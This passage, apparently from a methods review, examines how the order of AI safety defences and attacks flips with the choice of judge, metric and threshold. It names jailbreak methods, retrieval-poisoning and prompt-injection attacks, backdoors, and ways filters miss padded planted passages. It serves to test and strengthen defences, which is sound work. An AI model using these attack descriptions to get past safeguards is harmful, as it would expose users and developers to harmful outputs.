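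A full comparison would also need new planted records. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) point out that very strange text can be too hard to learn when fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights. They plant emails that a language model writes at high temperature, which are unusual but still readable. The amount of randomness that led to the most memorisation rose with the number of added weights, and was lower for attacks that reconstruct text than for membership inference. The most revealing test record can therefore depend on the number of added weights and the attacker's goal, as well as on the defence.

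## Does the order depend on who judges and what is counted?

The order of two defences can reverse when only the judge changes, because a judge can make more mistakes on one defence's answers than on the other's. The largest measured reversals are among attacks, but one study shows a reversal among defences against planted documents. The order can also change with how researchers measure a defence's drawbacks. The order of two filters can depend on how many false alarms each is allowed, and the order of two backdoor defences can depend on whether the model had a backdoor.

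### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second, a fine-tuned classifier, gives each answer a risk score. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows the StrongREJECT scoring instructions, which give refusals zero and score other answers higher if they are specific and convincing.

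The table shows average success rates over the three models, with ranks in brackets.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% (1) | 62.7% (1) | 2.7% (8) |
| PAIR | 91.3% (2) | 46.0% (2) | 20.7% (6) |
| Rewriting | 88.0% (3) | 15.3% (4) | 22.7% (5) |
| GCG | 66.0% (4=) | 21.3% (3) | 26.7% (4) |
| DeepInception | 66.0% (4=) | 0.0% (8) | 37.3% (2) |
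| AutoDAN | 63.3% (6) | 6.7% (5=) | 36.7% (3) |
| PAP | 62.0% (7) | 6.7% (5=) | 52.7% (1) |
| In-context attack | 14.0% (8) | 1.3% (7) | 15.3% (7) |

Replacing keyword matching with the model judge reverses the order of 20 of the 28 pairs of attacks, more than the half expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The attack that translates requests into low-resource languages falls from first to last. The researchers read the 50 final answers it produced on Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give the attacker nothing useful.

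The classifier is not consistently stricter or more lenient than the model judge. It scores DeepInception, which sets requests in a story, at 0% success, while the model judge scores it at 37.3%. Part of the disagreement may arise because, when an attack produced several answers, the classifier judged only one, picked by a separate scoring model, while the other two judges considered them all.

The model judge's ranking is not a reliable standard either. Nguyen and colleagues did not formally check it against human labels, and the judge, Qwen3-30B, also writes the prompts for PAP, the attack it ranks first.

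Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the order of two attacks under the model judge. On Vicuna, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single answer. With five answers for DeepInception and one search of up to five rounds for rewriting, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting lost both starting points and tries, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

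Drawing many answers per request also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will report a success on 63% of requests when each gets 100 harmless answers. In the test that drew 100 answers from Llama 2 for each unaltered request, the model judge reported success on half of the requests, the classifier on 80%, and keyword matching on 100%. One of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading.

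### When judge errors change the order

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two ways a comparison of success rates can fail. The rates may measure different things, as in the earlier comparison of one try with 392, and a perfect judge would not fix that. Or they may measure the same thing badly, for example because the judge makes mistakes.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that a judge might answer: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the result could plausibly cause harm. An absurd fake news story can fulfil the request without plausibly causing harm, so judges answering different questions can disagree about it without either being wrong. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none.

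The effect of plain mistakes is easier to calculate. Let α be the true success rate of an attack, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

If t and f are the same for defences A and B, the reported gap between them is (t − f)(α_A − α_B). As long as t is larger than f, the order is correct and the judge's mistakes cause only a level shift. A reversal requires the judge's error rates to differ between the defences.

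This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second. If attacks on the second system truly succeeded only 40% of the time, the judge would report 54%, making that system look 8 points less safe than the first when it is actually 10 points safer.

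Wan and colleagues measured such differences by giving eight judges the same answers from two models under one attack. According to their human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool, which is given only the answer, flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

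Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the human labels came from one person. Under the other six judges, the two models scored within a point of each other. Under all eight, a second attack was stronger than the first by 58 to 91 points. The choice of judge therefore matters most when the true difference is small or the judge's mistakes fall mainly on one side.

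### The same problem among defences

Defences can easily produce that kind of imbalance. Suppose defence A makes the model refuse in stock phrases but lets through 20% of attacks. Defence B lets through 5% and makes the model change the subject or write gibberish in response to the rest. Keyword matching would give attack success rates of 20% for A and 100% for B, because none of B's answers contains a refusal phrase. A judge that assesses whether the answers are useful would give 20% and 5%.

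*INSEP* found such differences between two defences against the removal of a model's refusals. On a sample of 500 harmful prompts, keyword matching and a model judge agreed on about 88% of the answers from the INSEP defence, but only 65% of those from a rival, ART. Keyword matching missed ART's evasive non-answers. The model judge was wrong about 37 of INSEP's answers, in one case recording a refusal when the model had given step-by-step instructions with a warning attached. Both kinds of error make INSEP look better relative to ART.

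*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a reversal. It compares three defences for models that look up documents before answering, where an attacker has planted passages that support a particular wrong answer. KeywordAgg answers from each passage separately and combines the results. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and resolves conflicts with what the model already knows. The third defence only tells the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

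The researchers scored the same saved responses twice, once by string matching and once with a model judge. String matching counts an attack as successful if the attacker's wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, while the judge counts it only if the response endorses that answer. The table shows successful attacks on 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with one planted passage per question.

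| Defence | String matching | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Cautious instruction | 70 | 55 |

TrustRAG does four points worse than KeywordAgg under string matching, a gap that could be due to chance. It does clearly better under the model judge, leading by 14 points (95% interval 4 to 24) on the 77 questions where the judge gave a definite verdict for both defences. String matching therefore mainly hides a real difference. On a second dataset, HotpotQA, it hid the whole benefit of TrustRAG. It counted 60 successful attacks both with and without the defence, while the model judge counted 11 with it and 35 without it.

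String matching understates how well TrustRAG works because its answers often mention the false claim in order to reject it. On HotpotQA, the defence appeared to prevent 20 successful attacks and introduce 20 new ones. When the researchers read these answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the new successes. In the other 14 apparent successes, the answer named the attacker's claim but questioned or rejected the evidence for it.

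The model judge gave a definite verdict on 69 answers, matching the human labels on 64 of them, but gave no definite verdict on another 26. For KeywordAgg and TrustRAG, the results apply to the researchers' adapted versions, not the original systems.

A judge can also favour a defence because the two are the same classifier. If a filter blocks whatever the judge would flag, the attack success rate is zero by construction. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) used human judges for this reason.

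### How accurate are the judges?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six common judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. One set, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers, including refusals, and the other, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 harder cases with no refusals. Five of the judges use a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that only their instructions and procedures differed.

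JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench, which uses its own trained classifier, agreed on 88.3% of the first set. The judge from JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, was among the weakest.

High agreement can be misleading when most attacks fail. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with 85.5% of the labels in JailMeter-Eva, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed with 77.9%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted about 30 failed attacks as successes and missed about 18 successful ones. These mistakes partly cancel, so the judge would report a success rate of 26% when the true rate is 22%. The reported rate can therefore be roughly correct even when many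 verdicts are wrong, and the mistakes may not cancel in the same way for another defence.

JADES's lead on JailbreakQR is also less reliable than it looks, because the same researchers built both the judge and the dataset. Its first place on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence, because the developers of a competing judge built that dataset.

A judge's accuracy varies from one test to another. The HarmBench classifier agreed with 88.3% of Mu's first set of labels, but with only 78.3% in the comparison that *JailbreakBench* (2024) used to choose its judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracy as low as 45% for the same classifier on one model's answers, where guessing would score 50%. The study's 6,642 human labels cover only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so they leave out the obvious refusals that most judges get right. The results therefore show how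 poorly judges separate real successes from false alarms, but do not measure their overall accuracy.

False alarms of this kind can still change a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack Best-of-N, which tries many altered versions of each request, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The study did not test defences that make a model produce garbled text, and warns that these may be even harder to judge.

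Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 answers (94.8%). It overstated the attacks' success on the other five, and only 4 of the 67 answers it flagged were incoherent.

The text a judge receives can matter as much as the choice of judge. *SoK* (2025) gave the HarmBench classifier the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's disguised version. The reported success rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

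### Over-refusal and broken answers

A safety measure can also score well by refusing harmless requests. Researchers call this over-refusal, and some set a limit on it. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* counts a classifier defence as breached if it has to refuse more than 5% of ordinary requests to stop an attack. A limit like this can change which measure ranks first. The tool filter that blocked every prompt injection in an earlier comparison would fail any strict utility requirement.

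Counting refusals is not enough, because a defence can ruin answers to safe prompts without refusing. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that defences altering a model's early layers could cut attack success to 0% while producing garbled text. A search for refusal phrases would record no over-refusal in such cases, so the paper uses a separate detector to count garbled answers to safe prompts.

Vague answers are harder to score. Dahal and Xiong asked 200 ordinary questions from Natural Questions under each defence, with no planted passages. The model judge then compared the answers with the correct ones.

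| Defence | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | Correct, leaving out uncertain | Correct, of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 42 | 66 | 69% | 46% |
| Cautious instruction | 83 | 61 | 56 | 58% | 42% |
| KeywordAgg | 71 | 52 | 77 | 58% | 36% |
| TrustRAG | 45 | 16 | 139 | 74% | 23% |

TrustRAG ranks first if answers the judge was uncertain about are left out and last if they count as failures. Dahal and Xiong draw no conclusion about its utility because the judge was often uncertain and matched human verdicts on correctness in only 50 of 98 cases. TrustRAG's low attack success may therefore come partly from answers too vague to endorse anything.

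### Detectors and false alarms

Researchers often compare filters by the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the filter's threshold. If every harmless document scored below 0.1 and every planted one scored between 0.2 and 0.4, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would catch none of the planted documents.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found almost exactly this with filters for planted documents. Their own filter had learned that planted passages are short. When they padded these passages to normal length with shuffled words, the filter's AUC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold. With a threshold that wrongly blocked 5% of ordinary documents, it would have missed 32.1%. In a related test, removing document length from the filter's inputs cut the share missed at the usual threshold from 98.8%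 to 2.6%.

The order of filters can also change. The table shows results for passages padded with ordinary sentences. RAGuard compares the probability of different parts of a document and the document's similarity to the question.

| Filter | AUC | Missed at usual threshold | False alarms at usual threshold | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.981 | 36.1% | 0.3% | 9.2% |
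| Kumar and Sahaym's filter | 0.880 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| RAGuard | 0.838 | 51.9% | 10.3% | 69.4% |

At their usual thresholds, RAGuard misses far fewer passages than Kumar and Sahaym's filter, but it wrongly blocks about one in ten ordinary documents. When both thresholds are set for a 5% false-alarm rate, Kumar and Sahaym's filter misses fewer. Each test used only 40 questions, and the researchers reimplemented RAGuard themselves, so the result is stronger evidence that the ranking depends on how the filters are compared than that either filter is better.

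Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use. Even a carefully chosen threshold may work for only one strength of attack. Dahal and Xiong set two detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate on HotpotQA. Each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that planted one passage per question, but none of the 96 that planted five.

### The baseline for a defence's cost

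The measured side effects of a defence also depend on the model it is applied to. In a backdoor attack, poisoned training data teaches a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Defences repair the model afterwards, and benchmarks report how much accuracy it loses on ordinary inputs. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows that the reported loss can reflect the original training more than the repair.

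BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, trains its models for the WaNet attack with a learning rate that never falls, which leaves them undertrained. Defences that train the models further then raise their accuracy, so removing the backdoor appears to improve accuracy. To separate the effect of further training from that of removing the backdoor, Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to a "twin", a model trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a backdoor. Three defences raised the twin's accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When the researchers changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points.

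The starting accuracy does not affect the order of defences tested on the same model. Each defence is scored by its drop in accuracy, from start to finish, and the starting accuracy cancels when two drops are compared. The order can be wrong when one defence's drop is measured on an undertrained model and another's on a well-trained one.

The order can also depend on whether the model has a backdoor. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for the BadNets attack. Negative numbers are gains.

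| Defence | Backdoored model | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

A developer who downloads a model may not know which column applies. If the chance of a backdoor is p, the expected cost is

(1 − p) × cost on the twin + p × cost on the backdoored model.

Fine-pruning ranks ahead of NAD when p is above about 24% and behind it when p is lower. Xu and colleagues report four such reversals for the BadNets attack, but they found them after their planned test had failed, and none held up for two other attacks, WaNet and Blended.

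## How many reported reversals are real?

Some reported reversals are far too large to be due to chance, but many depend on gaps that a second run could easily flip. For example, Sakib and colleagues found 35 reversals among 78 pairs of models. Their published figures imply that the gaps under both attack routes exceed sampling error in 21 of the 35, and in 17 after correcting for the number of pairs.

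### How chance reverses an order

Suppose measure A truly fails on 20% of harmful requests and measure B on 26%. A tester tries each on a separate sample of n = 50 requests. The standard error of the difference between the two failure rates is

√[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n],

which is 8.4 percentage points here, more than the true gap of 6 points. B will look safer than A in about 20% of such tests, and the two will tie in about 7%. If the tester runs the whole test twice, the two runs will give opposite orders about 29% of the time, although the protocol is the same. Detecting a gap of this size in 80% of tests, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 770 requests for each measure.

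Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests, did not repeat the full experiment, and do not claim statistical significance, but chance is unlikely to explain their largest reversals. When they changed the number and arrangement of tries, the attack DeepInception went from 32 points behind rewriting (about 3.4 standard errors) to 50 points ahead (about 5.9 standard errors).

Scores based on the worst of many answers can be noisier than averages. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues report that changing the random seed moved the success rate of individual tries by at most 0.32 points. But on Gemma-2-9B, the same change reduced the number of requests with at least one success in 100 tries from 15 to 8, because a few rare answers decided the result.

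Comparing defences that very rarely fail requires much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, that produces no harmful answers. This result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two rates. Comparing two defences with those rates would take about 47,000 requests for each, at the same 80% standard. A reversal between two defences that both score near zero on a few hundred requests is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

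### Reading the 44.9% inversion rate

Sakib and colleagues found an inversion rate of 44.9% between attacks through tool outputs and attacks through tool descriptions, with a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6%. The interval includes the 50% expected by chance, so the two rankings could be unrelated.

Noise pushes the inversion rate towards 50%, because chance alone puts two equally vulnerable models in opposite orders about half the time. The 45% rate is therefore not the share of pairs that truly reverse. The 21 reversals that exceed sampling error are those where both gaps are more than 1.96 standard errors, treating the attack attempts as independent. Gemini 3 Flash is involved in 11 of them. Among the 66 pairs that exclude that model, the inversion rate is 36%.

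Sakib and colleagues also compared the ranking for tool outputs with a ranking based on whichever attack route succeeded more often for each model in each task suite. Of the pairs of models, 15 (19.2%) changed order. The 50% baseline does not apply here because the two rankings share much of their data. In 34 of the 52 combinations of model and task suite, attacks through tool outputs succeeded at least as often as attacks through descriptions, so both rankings use the same success rate for those combinations.

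Gemini 3 Flash is also involved in 11 of these 15 reversals. Among the other 12 models, only four of 66 pairs change order, so testing tool outputs alone would give nearly the right worst-case order for them. It would still miss serious risks. For example, attacks on GPT-5.4 never succeeded through tool outputs but succeeded 29.4% of the time through descriptions.

### SafetyRepro

In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues measured how often the ranking of two models depends on settings that papers often omit. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and XSTest (excessive refusal). They used four prompt templates, three decoding settings, three numbers of worked examples and two scoring methods. One extracts a label from the model's written answer, and the other compares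 the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. This produced 48 configurations for each benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, which had 12.

For any pair of models, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which the first scores higher, N₋ the number in which it scores lower, and |C| the total. The flip rate is

min(N₊, N₋) / |C|.

Li and colleagues prove that this quantity is positive exactly when the observed scores contain at least one strict reversal. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not show that the reversal would happen again with new questions.

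The table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Orders seen, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | – | 25.0% | 3 |

If a coin toss decided the order of two models in each of 48 configurations, the flip rate would average about 44%. The rates for TruthfulQA and BBQ are about that high, so on each benchmark at least one pair of models has no consistent order. The scoring method explains part of this on TruthfulQA, because all 12 configurations gave the same order when Li and colleagues scored by probabilities alone.

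Some of the reversals are probably noise. Each benchmark had about 295 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 2 to 3 points. On ToxiGen, the three models' average scores fall within 5.4 points of each other. Li and colleagues did not test individual reversals for significance.

They did check whether the orders were stable in other ways. In four configurations on TruthfulQA, the order stayed the same in three random subsets of the questions, apart from one tie. This is a weak check because the subsets overlapped heavily, each containing 80% of the questions. When they stored the models' weights at 16 bits instead of 4, the order stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. They also found that an earlier version of their software had a serious bug that cut the test question off the end of long prompts. The published results come from a corrected rerun.

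These flip rates compare whole models, not safety measures, and none of the benchmarks tests resistance to jailbreaks.

### Orders that stayed the same

A change of protocol can reverse the ranking of attacks without changing the ranking of models. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced keyword matching with a model judge, 20 of 28 pairs of attacks changed order. But averaged over the attacks, the order of the models was the same under all three of their judges, with Llama 2 the safest, Qwen3 second and Vicuna the least safe.

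The unlearning methods that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested mostly kept their ranking as the number of sampled answers grew, partly because the scores share data. On TOFU, the researchers calculated leakage at every sample size from the same 200 answers to each question, so a set of answers that happened to favour one method could favour it at every sample size. Repeating the comparison with new answers and new training runs would test the ranking more strictly.

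Zhang and colleagues dropped a broad claim about defence types when further measurements did not support it. They compared an attack that re-expresses a request in a fixed form with one that alters its characters on each try. The re-expressing attack worked better against the self-check defence SAGE, and the character-altering attack worked better against separate filters. The character-altering attack got 93 of 100 requests past one filter, compared with 60 for the re-expressing attack. These numbers were the same for three models because the filter judges only the prompt.

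However, getting past a filter does not guarantee a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues counted harmful answers from the whole system, the altered requests did better in only four of six combinations of model and filter. They nearly tied in one of the others and did worse in the last. The researchers therefore say their results do not support the claim that filters generally reverse the ranking of attacks in deployed systems.

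Their data do contain a clear reversal between two defences on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. SAGE failed on 3 of 100 requests with altered characters, while the filter Llama Guard 3 failed on 16. On the re-expressed requests, SAGE failed on 67 and Llama Guard 3 on 13. Both gaps are more than three standard errors. The size of the reversal depends heavily on the model, since the two defences were only 2 points apart on the re-expressed requests with Gemma-2-9B and 8 points apart with Qwen2.5-7B.

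### Which comparisons get published

Researchers are probably more likely to publish a reversal than a stable order, because a reversal is more surprising. This selection can make noise look like a real reversal. If two equally good measures go through ten independent tests with no ties, the chance that all ten rank them in the same order is only 0.2%. A researcher who runs ten such tests and reports the two that disagree most will therefore almost always find a reversal, even though neither measure is better.

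The studies themselves show milder forms of selection. The main flip rates in *SafetyRepro* are the highest of three pairs. In the backdoor study, Xu and colleagues found their four reversals only after their planned test had failed. But selection can also favour stability, because a paper that introduces a new defence is more persuasive if the defence ranks first under every judge.

Studies that report scores for every measure under both protocols are less prone to this problem, because readers can count all the pairs. The table gives these counts for some of the comparisons of safety measures in earlier sections.

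| Measures compared | Change in protocol | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning methods, two benchmarks | 1 answer to 128 | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Unlearning methods | Full precision to 4 bits | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Prompt-injection defences on Gemini | Static attack to search attack | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Refusal measures on XSTest | Temperature 1 to 2 | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Unlearning methods | Before and after relearning | 29 of 91 (32%) |
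| Prompt-injection defences on Llama | Static attack to search attack | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Privacy defences | Ordinary records to planted records | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Unlearning methods | Score with privacy to score without | 19 of 28 (68%) |

Noise pushes these percentages towards 50%, so a low percentage is good evidence that the order is stable. A percentage near 50% could come from real reversals, noise or both.

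Researchers can also limit selection by recording their predictions before they run an experiment. Zhang and colleagues predicted that two changes to the wording of SAGE's instructions would strengthen it. Both changes weakened it in all eight tests, and the researchers published the failed prediction.

### How to test a reversal

The simplest improvement is to test both measures on the same requests. Requests that both measures pass or both fail then add nothing to the gap. If b requests fail only under A and c fail only under B, the gap is (c − b)/n and its standard error is

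√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Suppose A fails on 10 of 50 requests and B on 13, and nine of these requests are the same. Then only A fails on one request (b = 1) and only B fails on four (c = 4). Pairing the results by request lowers the standard error of the gap from 8.4 points to 4.4. The gap is still weak evidence, because five fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. Pairing helps less when the two measures fail on different requests, and measures with different weaknesses are the most likely to reverse.

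For more complicated scores, a tester can use a bootstrap, which involves drawing a new set of requests at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and then drawing answers to each request from those already collected. The tester recalculates the gap each time, and the spread of the results over thousands of repetitions gives an interval. Resampling only the answers would make the interval too narrow, because 100 answers to each of 50 requests still cover only 50 requests.

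Zhang and colleagues used a bootstrap to check whether turning off random sampling helped SAGE more than SelfDefend, which takes its verdict from a separate model. On the three smallest of their four models, the intervals for the difference excluded zero. On the largest, the difference was 27 points, but its interval, −7 to 60, included zero.

A tester can also check for an interaction by measuring how much the gap between A and B changes from one protocol to the other. But a gap can change greatly without changing sign. To establish a reversal, the tester must show that both gaps are real and have opposite signs, so the case for a reversal is only as strong as the evidence for the less certain gap. Sakib and colleagues' interaction test gives overwhelming evidence that models respond differently to the two attack routes, but it does not identify which pairs of models reverse.

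Testing many pairs produces false positives. With 78 pairs of equally vulnerable models, about four gaps would appear significant at the 5% level on each route. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/78, the next with 0.05/77, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Each reversal's p-value is the larger of the p-values for its two gaps. Of the 35 reversals between attack routes, 17 remain significant after this correction.

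The strongest check is to repeat the comparison on requests that played no part in finding the reversal. The reversal between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 passes a check of this kind. In all four task suites, Gemini is safer against attacks through tool outputs and GPT-4.1 is safer against attacks through descriptions, each by at least 14 points. The same reversal appeared in Sakib and colleagues' small test with different software. That test is weaker evidence than its 20 attempts per figure suggest, because the researchers ran each of four scenarios five times at temperature 0.

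Statistical tests can only help rule out chance as the cause of a reversal. They do not make a comparison valid when the scores measure different things, a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues argue is common in published comparisons of attack success rates.

### Grading the cases

The table grades the main reversals between safety measures by how well the evidence supports them. Each row shows how far the first measure was ahead under the first protocol and how far behind under the second, in percentage points (for the SimNPO row, hundredths of a score from 0 to 1). In well-supported cases, sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap. In suggestive cases, one gap is probably real but the other could easily be chance. In cases within noise, neither gap is clearly larger than sampling error.

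| Grade | Measures | Change in protocol | Ahead by | Then behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | DFKD and SELENA | Ordinary records to planted records | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| Well supported | Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 | Attack DSN to attack Refusal | 59 | 94 |
| Well supported | SAGE and Llama Guard 3 | Altered characters to re-expressed requests | 13 | 54 |
| Well supported | NPO and SURE | Full precision to 4 bits | 13 | 50 |
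| Well supported | SimNPO and GradDiff | Score with privacy to score without | 52 | 38 |
| Suggestive | WildGuard and SemanticSmooth | Plain request to attack as sent | 2 | 46 |
| Suggestive | KeywordAgg and TrustRAG | String matching to model judge | 4 | 14 |
| Suggestive | MELON and Model Armor | Static attack to search attack | 10 | 13 |
| Suggestive | LoUK and BLUR-NPO | 1 answer to 128 | 6 | 5 |
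| Suggestive | BLUR-NPO and RULE-NPO | 1 answer to 128 | 3 | 11 |
| Suggestive | Ordinary sampling and SafeDecoding | Temperature 1 to 2 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Within noise | Repeating the request and no defence | Tool outputs to tool descriptions | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Within noise | Repeating the request and spotlighting | Tool outputs to tool descriptions | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Within noise | SimNPO and NPO | Ordinary leakage score to worst of 64 answers | 3.0 | 0.5 |
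| Within noise | TPC and RGD | Temperature 1 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The grades account only for sampling error. The two well-supported unlearning cases (NPO and SURE, SimNPO and GradDiff) have no published error intervals, and new training runs could change the gaps. Some of the cases within noise depend on very small differences in counts. For example, the 0.7-point gap between repeating the request and spotlighting corresponds to 77 versus 76 successful attacks out of 141.

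## How should a safety claim be worded, and how should one choose when no measure wins everywhere?

A safety claim means little unless it states the test conditions. For example, Luo and Han sent Llama 2 7B plainly worded harmful requests up to 80 times each, and the model gave a harmful answer at least once for 9% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model plainly worded requests 50 times each, and the figure was 83%. The two tests used different requests, temperatures and judges. When the best measure depends on the conditions, the developer must also decide how much each condition matters.

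Chouldechova and colleagues separate what a tester observed from what the tester concludes. "A failed on 5% of requests in this test and B on 8%" only describes a result. "A fails less often than B on requests of this kind" also needs a representative sample and an uncertainty interval. "A is safer than B" needs both of these and an argument that the test measures safety.

### A template for a claim

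To make a success rate meaningful, Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to state what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, what the attacker knows and can do, and how the test combines several answers to one request. The table turns these requirements into a template and applies it to OpenAI's recent statement that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

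| Part of the claim | What to state | In the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model and its active safeguards | Model only |
| Requests | Their source, number and topic | Topic only |
| Attacker's access | Text answers, token probabilities or internal weights | Missing |
| Attacker's budget | Tries, computing power and any adaptation to the defence | Missing |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p and system prompt | Missing |
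| Judge | Who or what decides, with error rates for each system | Missing |
| Metric | Average answer or worst of k answers | Refusal rate, without k |
| Utility | Performance on legitimate requests at the same settings | Missing |
| Interval | Uncertainty in each rate | Missing |

A complete version might read as follows. The two refusal rates are OpenAI's, but all the other details are invented.

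> Without separate filters, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 34 of 400 disguised requests for prohibited help with hacking (8.5%, 95% interval 6% to 12%). GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 164 (41%, 95% interval 36% to 46%). The attacker saw only text answers and sent each request once, using jailbreaks collected before either model existed. Both models answered at temperature 1. A model judge identified refusals. A human check found that, for both models, the judge missed 2% of refusals and wrongly counted 1% of other answers as refusals. Astra also refused 3% of legitimate security questions, and Sol refused 2%.

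This version supports only a claim about single tries. If Astra were equally likely to fail on every request and Sol always failed on the same 41% of requests, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed on 59% of requests to Astra but only 41% of requests to Sol.

The definition of success needs just as much care. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A definition published before the release would have given both sides a standard to argue from. The definition would also have to be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that defining harm as "the answer contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be precise but useless.

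### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards to describe the tests they ran on a new model. Their summaries often leave out the details in the template, even when the body contains some of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Its summary calls Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date" on an external prompt-injection benchmark, but does not give the success rate, the number of tries or whether the attacks were adaptive. The summary also reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, but does not say how much testing was done. Finding none in ten thousand hours would be much stronger evidence than finding none in ten. Later sections of the card cover both kinds of test and may include these details.

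Anthropic is clearer about safeguards and commits to noting which version it used in each test. But the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. To know what stopped an attack, a reader needs a list of the active filters. According to the card, figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own reports or from public leaderboards, so a gap between two companies' models may result from different protocols.

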